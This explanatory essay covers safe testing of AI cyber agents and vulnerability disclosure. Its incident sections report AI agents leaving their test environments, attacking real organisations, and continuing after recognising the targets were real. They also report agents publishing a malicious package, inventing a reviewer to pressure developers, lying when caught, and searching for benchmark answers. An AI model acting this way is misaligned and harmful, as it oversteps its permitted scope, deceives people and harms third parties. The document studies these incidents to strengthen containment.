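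Attacking one's own offline copy raises neither problem, because the researcher controls the machine. An agent that leaves the offline copy without being told to is a harder case. Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, so a team that honestly believed its network was closed would have a reasonable defence. That defence probably gets weaker once the team has seen signs that its agents are reaching outside the network.

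### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had reduced safeguards, and controls were meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

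Fortune (2026) reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own account of the incident said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that this behaviour first appeared more than two months before the breach. OpenAI was also slow to learn what its agents had done. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that the company discovered its responsibility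 when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI promises tighter network controls across its research, regular automated security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. It also concludes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it had not applied them to the systems involved.

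Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to analyse the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report doesn't cover the earlier months in which OpenAI could have noticed the problem.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

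After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in the instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular.

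In the worst case, Irregular had given an invented target company a name that matched a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

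The models responded differently when the targets began to look real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The internal model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

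Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It is somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped, but warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The operational failure, a false instruction, explains why a model would attack a real company by mistake, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after noticing the mistake.

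The earliest of these break-ins took place in April, and nobody noticed them until July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. Spot checks would probably have missed them too. If someone had read 1,000 of the transcripts at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since committed to continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on the companies that supply its tests.

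### The maintainer in AISI's test

AISI, the UK institute, had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

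On July 28, 2026, security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates may not apply to other tests, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left messages and account details on the code-hosting site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

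In the most serious case, Mythos 5 mistook two software developers unconnected to the test for legitimate targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It proposed a change to a real open-source project that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained malicious code. It then invented an independent reviewer to vouch for the change and emailed the developers, pressing them to accept it. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent claimed to have made an innocent mistake and replaced the code with a new malicious version.

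The attack failed because people were careful. According to SC Media, a member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and one of the project's developers closed the proposal. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented an attack from succeeding.

A faulty prompt contributed by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted range. But the agent also went out of bounds in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had reasons to expect trouble, since it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and had reported, a week before the alert, that it found cheating in every cyber capability evaluation it ran. Willison was surprised to learn that the agents had no network sandbox, and thought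 the result was "entirely unsurprising".

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1, it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and changed how it designs evaluations, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

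Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, and Meta, Google and Moonshot AI have since disclosed undesired behaviour by their own agents.

### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

Anthropic thought that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Later experiments on Mythos 5 cast doubt on this. AISI edited a summary of the model's actions so far to explain that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, then gave the model the summary and let it continue. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When researchers asked, the model often agreed that going ahead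 would be harmful, and then went ahead.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The replays started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary test would lead to an attack. The difference between models suggests that instructions that work for one model can fail with another, and a team testing a new model can't know in advance whether its instructions will work.

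### The same attack in a simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a test that measured similar behaviour without exposing anyone to it. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra before its public release, had no internet access. It received a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task, and the software projects it could reach were part of the simulation, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

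Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). As in July, the agent invented identities, and it used them to argue against accurate security reviews. This time it sometimes got its code approved. Once AISI understood what was happening on GitHub, it had to stop the agent immediately, so nobody knows how far the attack would have gone. In the simulation, the researchers could let every attack run to the end and count the ones that succeeded.

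Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to a list of local systems. It often asked for permission first, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack more freely because it expects no harm, or behave better because it suspects someone is watching. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would do this to real projects. They are more useful for comparing models, and the comparison gives no evidence that newer models will stay within bounds on their own.

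### Maintainers as research subjects

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota deliberately experimented on Linux kernel maintainers to see whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into the kernel by disguising them as minor fixes. They sent the maintainers a few such patches under false names. They said they pointed out the flaws before anyone could merge the patches, and that none of the faulty code entered the kernel. The university's ethics board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects.

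Kernel maintainers objected because the study tested whether particular people, many of them busy volunteers, would notice a deception, and none of them had agreed to take part. In April 2021, after another member of the research group sent patches that looked like another such test, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted. Maintainers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found that most were sound but 39 needed correcting. Much of the work the study caused was therefore done by people who had nothing to do with it.

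Security conferences now examine this kind of harm more closely. The IEEE symposium set up a committee to review the ethics of submitted papers, and USENIX Security, another leading conference, has required every paper to discuss ethics since 2025. University approval is no longer enough if the work put outsiders at risk.

The developers in AISI's test were in much the same position as the kernel maintainers, although AISI did not intend to experiment on anyone. Strangers using false names tried to get malicious code past them, and the developers learned why only afterwards. Researchers who need to know how real maintainers respond can ask a project's leaders for permission and recruit reviewers who agree to see some doctored changes over the coming months. A particular change can still surprise the reviewers, and they work on a copy of the project that nobody will release. Simulated maintainers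 are enough for questions about the agent rather than the reviewers.

### A protocol for testing agents

The incidents suggest what a team should settle before its first run. The table applies this to a test on capread.

| | Before the first run | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A private copy of capread, with invented company names that match no real website | Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target |
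| Network | No route to the internet, with tools and packages supplied from a local store | Anthropic and Irregular both thought the network was closed |
| Credentials | New accounts for each run that work nowhere else, with nothing shared between runs | AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left |
| Monitoring | Automatic checks of all traffic and every transcript during the run | Break-ins from April came to light in July |
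| Stopping rule | Any contact with an outside system or person halts all runs | OpenAI did not act on signs that its agents were getting out |
| Notification | A list of whom to call, including the owners, maintainers and hosting site | Anthropic identified its incidents on July 24 and told the organisations on July 27 |

A team should test the network from the inside rather than rely on a diagram or a supplier's assurances. Agents can help with this. AISI's engineers, for example, had models search their research platform for misconfigurations. The team should also check what an agent could learn about them from its workspace. In an earlier AISI experiment, a sandboxed agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member, despite precautions.

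Researchers can monitor a test without weakening it. They switch off classifiers because blocked requests would hide what the model can do, but they can leave a classifier on if it only raises an alarm. The rule for stopping the test then needs an exact trigger and a person with the authority to enforce it, since a team that has waited days for a result will be tempted to dismiss an alarm. If an agent asks for permission to go further, the automatic answer should be no.

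Some questions require testing a live service. The team then needs the owner's written permission, specifying the systems, dates and permitted actions, and the rest of the protocol still applies. Many open-source projects run on machines that belong to someone else, such as GitHub, so a maintainer's permission may not be enough.

### Is an isolated test still realistic?

The main objection to isolation is that real attackers have the internet. They can download tools, read about a target's software and look up published exploits, and an agent that can't do the same may appear less dangerous than it is. AISI gave this as its reason for leaving internet access on. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk.

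A closed network keeps much of this realism if researchers put the tools and documentation in it beforehand. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI's Zero Energy range ran without internet access. The two Astra models still solved it in 23 of 24 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the other. Help Net Security reports that the models built and repaired their own tools. Isolation did not hide their ability, though the router mistake made their task easier.

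Internet access can also make a score less meaningful, because a high score may show only that the agent found the answers online. In ProgramBench, agents with internet access looked up the original code, and OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face for help with ExploitGym.

Isolation still limits what researchers can test. Zero Energy had no real users and no cloud identity services, which most organisations rely on. Researchers can't easily reproduce another company's cloud in a closed network, so some attacks will remain hard to test without that company's cooperation. A team can start in isolation and, when a result depends on an outside service, connect to that named service with its owner's agreement, opening one connection at a time.

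Better simulations will still need a closed network. Test designers add convincing companies, websites and people so that a model behaves as it would in the real world. But a model that can't tell the simulation from the real world may also treat a real company as part of the exercise, as Claude did. As simulations become more convincing, designers can rely less on the model to notice when it has left the test.

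## What should researchers report, publish and withhold?

An agent working on a private copy of capread may find a flaw that also exists on every website that runs the program. The researcher then has to give the maintainers enough detail to repair the flaw without helping attackers exploit it. Coordinated disclosure works only if maintainers have time to act on the report and nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, and agents have made both conditions less likely to hold.

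### One finding, from discovery to publication

The researcher first reproduces the flaw by running the short caption file on a clean copy of capread's latest version. This rules out a crash caused by the agent's own debugging code and a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed. The agent that found the flaw shouldn't also confirm it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) advises developers to keep the two steps separate because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities.

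The next step is triage, which determines whether the flaw matters. A working proof of concept isn't enough to show that it does. The maintainers of Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, close about 95% of the reports they receive, many of which include a working proof of concept, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, an introduction to security advisories on GitHub. Each project decides which uses it supports. If capread's manual told people to run it only on their own files, the maintainers could reasonably call the oversized number an ordinary bug, even though a website that ignored the manual would still be leaking its visitors' data.

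The private report should give the affected version, the cause, the caption file and, if possible, a suggested fix. The sender should also be able to answer questions. Christopher Robinson, the OpenSSF's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that many people who now send reports don't know enough to do so.

Secrecy rules can also keep a report from the people who need it. Companies in Project Glasswing at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed this rule in May 2026, so a company that finds a flaw in an open-source library may now tell the library's maintainers.

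On GitHub, the report goes to whoever administers the project, usually one person. The maintainers can write the fix in a temporary private copy of the code, but the project's automatic tests don't run there, so they have to test it by hand. The merged fix appears in the public code under the title "Merge commit from fork". Anyone who recognizes the title can guess that the change repairs a vulnerability, so the release should follow immediately. Alpha-Omega also warns that publishing the advisory deletes the private copy, including every alternative the maintainers discussed. A researcher who wants to study how people repair flaws has to ask for a copy before then.

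Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some don't. Of the first 75 high or critical flaws that maintainers fixed after a report from Anthropic, ten had no public advisory. Users of those projects might have mistaken an urgent update for a routine one.

The technical account comes last, and explains the cause so that other developers can look for the same mistake in their own code. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports that are submitted from December 1, 2026 and earn at least $10,000 in its main reward programme. It will publish them no sooner than 30 days after the fix, and hopes that both people and agents will learn from them.

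### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Vendors have usually had 90 days to fix a flaw before its details are published. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a fix within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. If the fix came out on day 47, the team published on day 77. Anthropic had a similar rule but waited about 45 days after a fix. Without a deadline, a vendor could leave a flaw open for years while its users knew nothing about it.

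Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026. Project Zero will now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline, from January 2027, of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default.

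The table shows when details of capread's flaw would become public if a researcher reported it on day 0.

| Policy | No fix | Fix released on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Day 90 | About day 65 |
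| Anthropic, reports from January 1, 2027 | Day 30 if high or critical, otherwise day 45 | Day 50 for full technical details |
| OpenAI | No set date | No set date |

Project Zero's change initially gives quick maintainers more time. If they fix capread on day 20, the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 50. They won't lose time until 2028. Anthropic's new rule rewards a fix more directly. A maintainer who fixes a severe flaw on day 29 keeps the full technical details private until day 59, but if the maintainer misses the deadline, the flaw may be published on day 30.

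Flaws that attackers are already using have a much shorter deadline. Anthropic aims to disclose them after seven days, with a possible seven-day extension.

Project Zero shortened its deadline because it thinks secrecy protects users less than it used to. Attackers with agents may find the same flaw during the 90 days, and once a fix is public, they can quickly work out what it repairs. Withholding the details for another month after that protects few people and may give users a false sense of safety. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year, so it has less time to negotiate with each vendor over what counts as fixed.

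How much a shorter deadline helps depends on how often somebody else finds the same flaw. If the chance of this is *r* each day, the chance that it happens within *T* days is

P(found again) = 1 − (1 − r)^T

If there is a 1% chance each day that somebody else finds the flaw, the chance that they find it is 26% within 30 days and 60% within 90 days. A long disclosure deadline then leaves many users exposed to people who already know about the flaw. If the daily chance is 0.1%, those figures fall to 3% and 9%, and rushing a volunteer maintainer to fix the flaw gains little.

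The evidence on how often different people find the same flaw is mixed. Anthropic wrote that it is seeing more rediscovery, as quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, has also complained about duplicates. But duplicates also increase when more people send reports, particularly if they all run similar models. Unit 42, however, found that others had published only 85 of NOVA's 14,090 findings, although that count misses flaws that others had found and kept private. The rate is probably much higher for OpenSSL, which many teams now search, than for an obscure package, so a single deadline can't suit both.

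Shorter deadlines also put pressure on people who are already busy. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying.

Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero answered that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. This is good evidence that a volunteer project can deal with a few well-prepared reports in a month. It is weaker evidence about a project that receives fifty. Project Zero also reports only flaws that it considers serious and can demonstrate.

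Anthropic's figure of two weeks for the average severe fix probably understates how long these fixes take. It dates from May 2026, when maintainers had fixed only 75 of about 530 severe flaws, so it leaves out the slowest fixes, which were still unfinished. Anthropic has since had to extend its own deadline, giving maintainers another 30 days on high and critical flaws that had passed the 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

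The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero ignores severity because a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a mild one. Anthropic sets a longer deadline for milder flaws, which lets a maintainer who can't fix everything in a month fix the severe ones first. However, the deadline then depends on who rates the flaw, and maintainers have rated far fewer flaws high or critical than Anthropic's model has. Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating, which is sensible when the maintainer knows how people use the program.

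### More reports than maintainers can handle

Robinson estimated that a popular open-source project normally receives two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one receives one a month. Some projects now receive hundreds at once. OpenSSL's security inbox grew from about 9 messages a month to as many as 70. Of some 400 reports, 43, or roughly one in nine, became published flaws, but someone had to read all the reports to identify them.

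An ImageMagick maintainer said that understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could start. At that rate, OpenSSL's 70 messages a month would take 35 to 70 hours to understand. OpenSSL has experienced developers to share this work, but many smaller projects have one person who does it in the evening.

Poor contributions add to the load. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. People running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of proposed code changes were low quality or AI-generated. This estimate groups low-quality changes, which people can also write, with AI-generated changes, which can be good. Large projects now rank burnout above code quality among their concerns.

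curl tried to discourage bad reports by no longer paying for good ones. It also stopped accepting reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles them for many companies, but went back a month later, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). By April 2026, Stenberg said that the junk had stopped and that curl was getting more and more "really good security reports", nearly all prepared with AI. Ending the payments may have helped, but models had also improved. Good reports are harder to dismiss, so the work moved from rejecting reports to fixing flaws.

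Anthropic's figures show this second problem. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had fixed 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that it could miss a fix released without an advisory, but it acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system.

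The backlog has grown since then. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of reported flaws across all severities rose by 3,491, or about 21 a day, and the number with known fixes rose by 532, or about three a day. The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At that rate, fixing all of those would take nearly four years.

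Four years is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports are wrong, some describe flaws that maintainers won't consider worth fixing, and Anthropic doesn't learn of every repair. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71%), so most are reaching someone. But even if half of the outstanding reports needed no fix, the rest would take almost two years at the current pace.

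Anthropic says it has yet to report many real flaws because it lacks the capacity. Its dashboard lists 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed by November, of which the company had sent 1,862 to maintainers. The other 4,147 include duplicates and flaws that maintainers wouldn't fix, as well as those still to be reported.

Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses in spring 2026, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies not having to wait for volunteers and a disclosure process. The model can evidently help with repairs, but open-source projects lack people with the time to check them.

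Sending every finding at once would start all the deadlines on the same day. Anthropic's new policy therefore commits the company to agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports. Pacing protects maintainers, but it also leaves users exposed to flaws that the researcher has found but not yet reported. The deadline runs from the report, so a flaw with a 30-day deadline may become public several months after it was found. Researchers should publish the dates of both discovery and report so that readers can see this delay.

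### Sending fewer reports, with fixes

GitHub and Microsoft tried to do more of the work before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot, Codename MDASH, that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced each flaw by hand and worked out a fix, averaging about two days per project, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

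By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. But the six projects, which include ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, came from a group that GitHub already funds, while many of the 680 projects that received Anthropic's reports may have nobody paid to respond. The reduction from thousands to 99 isn't an error rate, because the team removed duplicates as well as mistakes.

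Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release. If the other 41 were already in the projects' public code, attackers could read them before most users could install them. Counting all fixes together can make users look safer than they are, so researchers should report released fixes separately.

Extending the pilot to every project that needs help would be hard. If the whole team needs two days for each project, the 680 projects in Anthropic's count would take 1,360 days. More staff or better automatic checks would shorten this. But a Netty maintainer said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on the limited time of maintainers, who still have to read and test each proposed repair.

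Suggested fixes save time only if they are correct. OpenSSF warns that AI patches often treat the symptom rather than the underlying flaw, break neighbouring features or introduce new security problems. Shen and colleagues found similar problems when they tested repairs with more than one crash input. OpenSSF recommends automatic tests and human review before merging any AI patch, and a permanent test for each repaired flaw to catch it if it returns.

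Money would help too. AI and cloud companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF, both part of the Linux Foundation, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. In the same article, Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said grants alone won't solve the problem, because overworked projects need people to help sort the reports.

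A contributor to a security mailing list archived at Openwall (2026) worried that when maintainers use public AI services to write a fix, the services may train on what they type, and details of the unfixed flaw could later reach other users. Training a new model takes time, so a short embargo limits this risk. Maintainers can avoid most of it by using a service that doesn't keep or train on the data, or a model that runs on the project's own machine.

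### Proving a finding without revealing it

The fingerprints that Anthropic publishes for its secret findings are known as hash commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, the fingerprint. For capread's flaw, the commitment would work like this:

1. Anthropic writes the finding as a text file that contains the project's name, the location and cause of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a fingerprint of the proof of concept. Fixed rules for spacing and the order of the fields ensure that the same content always produces the same file.
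2. It runs the file through a public function called SHA-3-512, which produces a fingerprint of 512 bits.
3. It publishes the fingerprint and a date but keeps the file private.
4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the published file through the same function and compare the result with the old fingerprint.

Changing the stated length in the file from 5,000 to 5,001 would produce a completely different fingerprint. To cheat, Anthropic would have to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint. That would take about 2^256 attempts by brute force, far more than any computer could make, so Anthropic can't commit to a vague report and replace it with a precise one after somebody else publishes the flaw.

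The fingerprint also doesn't reveal the report, as long as nobody can guess the text. If the file contained only "capread: missing length check", an attacker could try short phrases about popular programs until one matched the fingerprint. A real report is too long and detailed to guess this way. People who commit to short messages usually add random characters to make them hard to guess.

A matching fingerprint proves that the text existed when the fingerprint became public. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that an agent found it, that nobody found it earlier or that Anthropic told the maintainers. Anthropic notes that the date listed beside an entry comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it made or first published the fingerprint, so the date needs an outside check. A copy of the ledger that someone saved on a known day is better evidence of when the entry existed.

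A company could also commit to thousands of guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because fingerprints stay on it permanently, even when Anthropic withdraws the finding. Readers can therefore compare the number of findings revealed with the number that remain secret or were withdrawn. The ledger held 7,349 entries by November.

Outsiders can't yet use the ledger to confirm Anthropic's totals. VulnCheck pointed out that the ledger listed 27 fixed vulnerabilities in June 2026, while Anthropic was claiming 88 with advisories. The gap may exist because entries stay hidden until their disclosure periods end, but outsiders had no way to check this.

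In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of revealing a little more (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the affected project or vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. Companies that build the product into their own software can then prepare for an update. If the product is a small open-source project, though, attackers might use the announcement to decide where to point their agents. A fingerprint is safer for a project like capread because it doesn't reveal the project's name.

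### Should a benchmark be public?

Benchmark builders face the same choice with less time pressure. Spence and colleagues keep SRE-Bench's binaries private and test models on request. CWE-bench withholds 150 tasks, while Zhang and colleagues publish all of MobileCyBench. Unit 42 does not name any of the projects that NOVA searched.

Publishing everything makes mistakes easiest to find, because other researchers can rerun the agents, inspect the graders and discover that a probe misses an attack. They can also reuse the probes instead of writing their own. But later models may train on the published answers, and a public collection of attacks could help someone target people who haven't updated their apps.

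Holding back some of a benchmark's tasks, as CWE-bench does, is a good compromise between full publication and secrecy. Outsiders can study the public tasks, and the builders can compare a model's scores on the public and hidden sets. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public one may have memorised the answers. An independent organisation should hold the hidden tasks where possible, so that a builder who also sells a model isn't grading its own product.

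Unit 42 has a stronger reason for secrecy, because many of NOVA's findings concern real software that may still be unfixed. That justifies withholding the project names, but only temporarily. Unit 42 could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding now and reveal the text once the maintainers release a fix. It could also let an outside firm check a random sample of the 14,090 findings and publish only the number it confirms.

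Most readers can check a result without the exploit, although researchers often defend releasing one as necessary for reproduction. Readers can compare the reported cause with the public fix, run a regression test and rerun the agent on planted flaws. Someone does have to run the exploit to verify a claim that an agent gained control of a program, but two or three independent evaluators can do that privately. Publishing the exploit adds little evidence and gives attackers a finished tool they can use for as long as people run the old version.

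An agent can often build an exploit from the fix, so withholding the exploit doesn't make the rest of the release harmless. But building one still takes an attacker time and money, and many attackers don't have access to the most capable models. The table gives a release plan for a real flaw and for the study that found it.

| Artefact | Who should receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Raw findings | The research team, and maintainers who ask for them | Before triage |
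| Confirmed report, proof of concept and suggested fix | The maintainers | At a pace agreed with them, or at once if attackers are using the flaw |
| Fingerprint of the report | Everyone | When the researcher sends the report |
| Advisory | Everyone | With the release that contains the fix |
| Explanation of the cause | Everyone | About 30 days after the fix, or at the disclosure deadline |
| Test that triggers the old flaw | The maintainers first, then everyone | After users have had time to update |
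| Working exploit | Evaluators who need to confirm the claim, and maintainers who ask for it | Under a written agreement |
| Full agent transcripts | Independent reviewers | After the study, with any secrets or personal data removed |
| Agent's budget, settings, failures and refusals | Everyone | With the results |
| Benchmark tasks | Everyone for the public set, an independent tester for the hidden set | With the results |

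The plan fails when nobody maintains the project. Anthropic's policy is to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply and publish when the deadline expires. Without a maintainer, publishing can't lead to a fix, and it alerts attackers to a flaw that will stay open. But silence leaves users relying on a program that nobody will repair. Before publishing, the researcher can reduce the harm by looking for developers who build the code into their own products, since they can fix their copies or take over the project. If none respond, the researcher should publish a notice that explains how to switch off the faulty feature or replace the program, and leave out the proof of concept.

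## Who should have access to capable agents, and which side gains?

Capable agents can help both attackers and defenders, so some developers try to favour defenders by giving them the strongest models first. This works only if defenders can use the head start and attackers can't find the same flaws with unrestricted models.

### Why defenders might gain

Any released version of a program contains a fixed number of flaws. Each one that maintainers fix leaves one fewer for attackers to find, as long as the repair doesn't add new ones. People searching a large project by hand rarely come close to finding them all. Agents might get much closer, because they can search the same code hundreds of times, as Anthropic's agents did with OpenBSD.

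Maintainers can also search for flaws first. If capread's maintainers have an agent check each change before a release, they can fix a new flaw before anyone runs the new code, when an attacker has nothing to gain from the flaw.

Fuzzing is the usual precedent for this hope. The Atlantic Council notes that Google's OSS-Fuzz has fuzzed critical open-source projects continuously since 2016. An attacker who runs an ordinary fuzzer on one of those projects now mostly repeats work Google has already done.

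### Why attackers might gain

An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maintainers fix 90. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the other ten, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 65%

Even after the maintainers have fixed 90% of the flaws, the attacker still succeeds about two times in three. They would have to fix 99 flaws to bring the chance down to 10%. More than twenty years ago, the security researcher Ross Anderson similarly argued that attackers have the advantage when there are many flaws that are each hard to find.

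The calculation assumes that the attacker's search is independent of the maintainers'. If both use the same agent, the ten remaining flaws are ones that this agent tends to miss, so the attacker's chance of finding one is lower than calculated. An attacker with a different agent would have a better chance, so maintainers have good reason to search with more than one.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install a fix. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

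Old versions are the hardest part of the problem. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes "immortal" flaws, which stay in a product permanently because its vendor no longer updates it. It also describes flaws that developers removed by accident while rewriting code. The newest version no longer contains these flaws, but nobody published a warning, so people running an older version have no particular reason to update. The source code of old open-source releases usually stays public, and an agent can search it as easily as the latest version.

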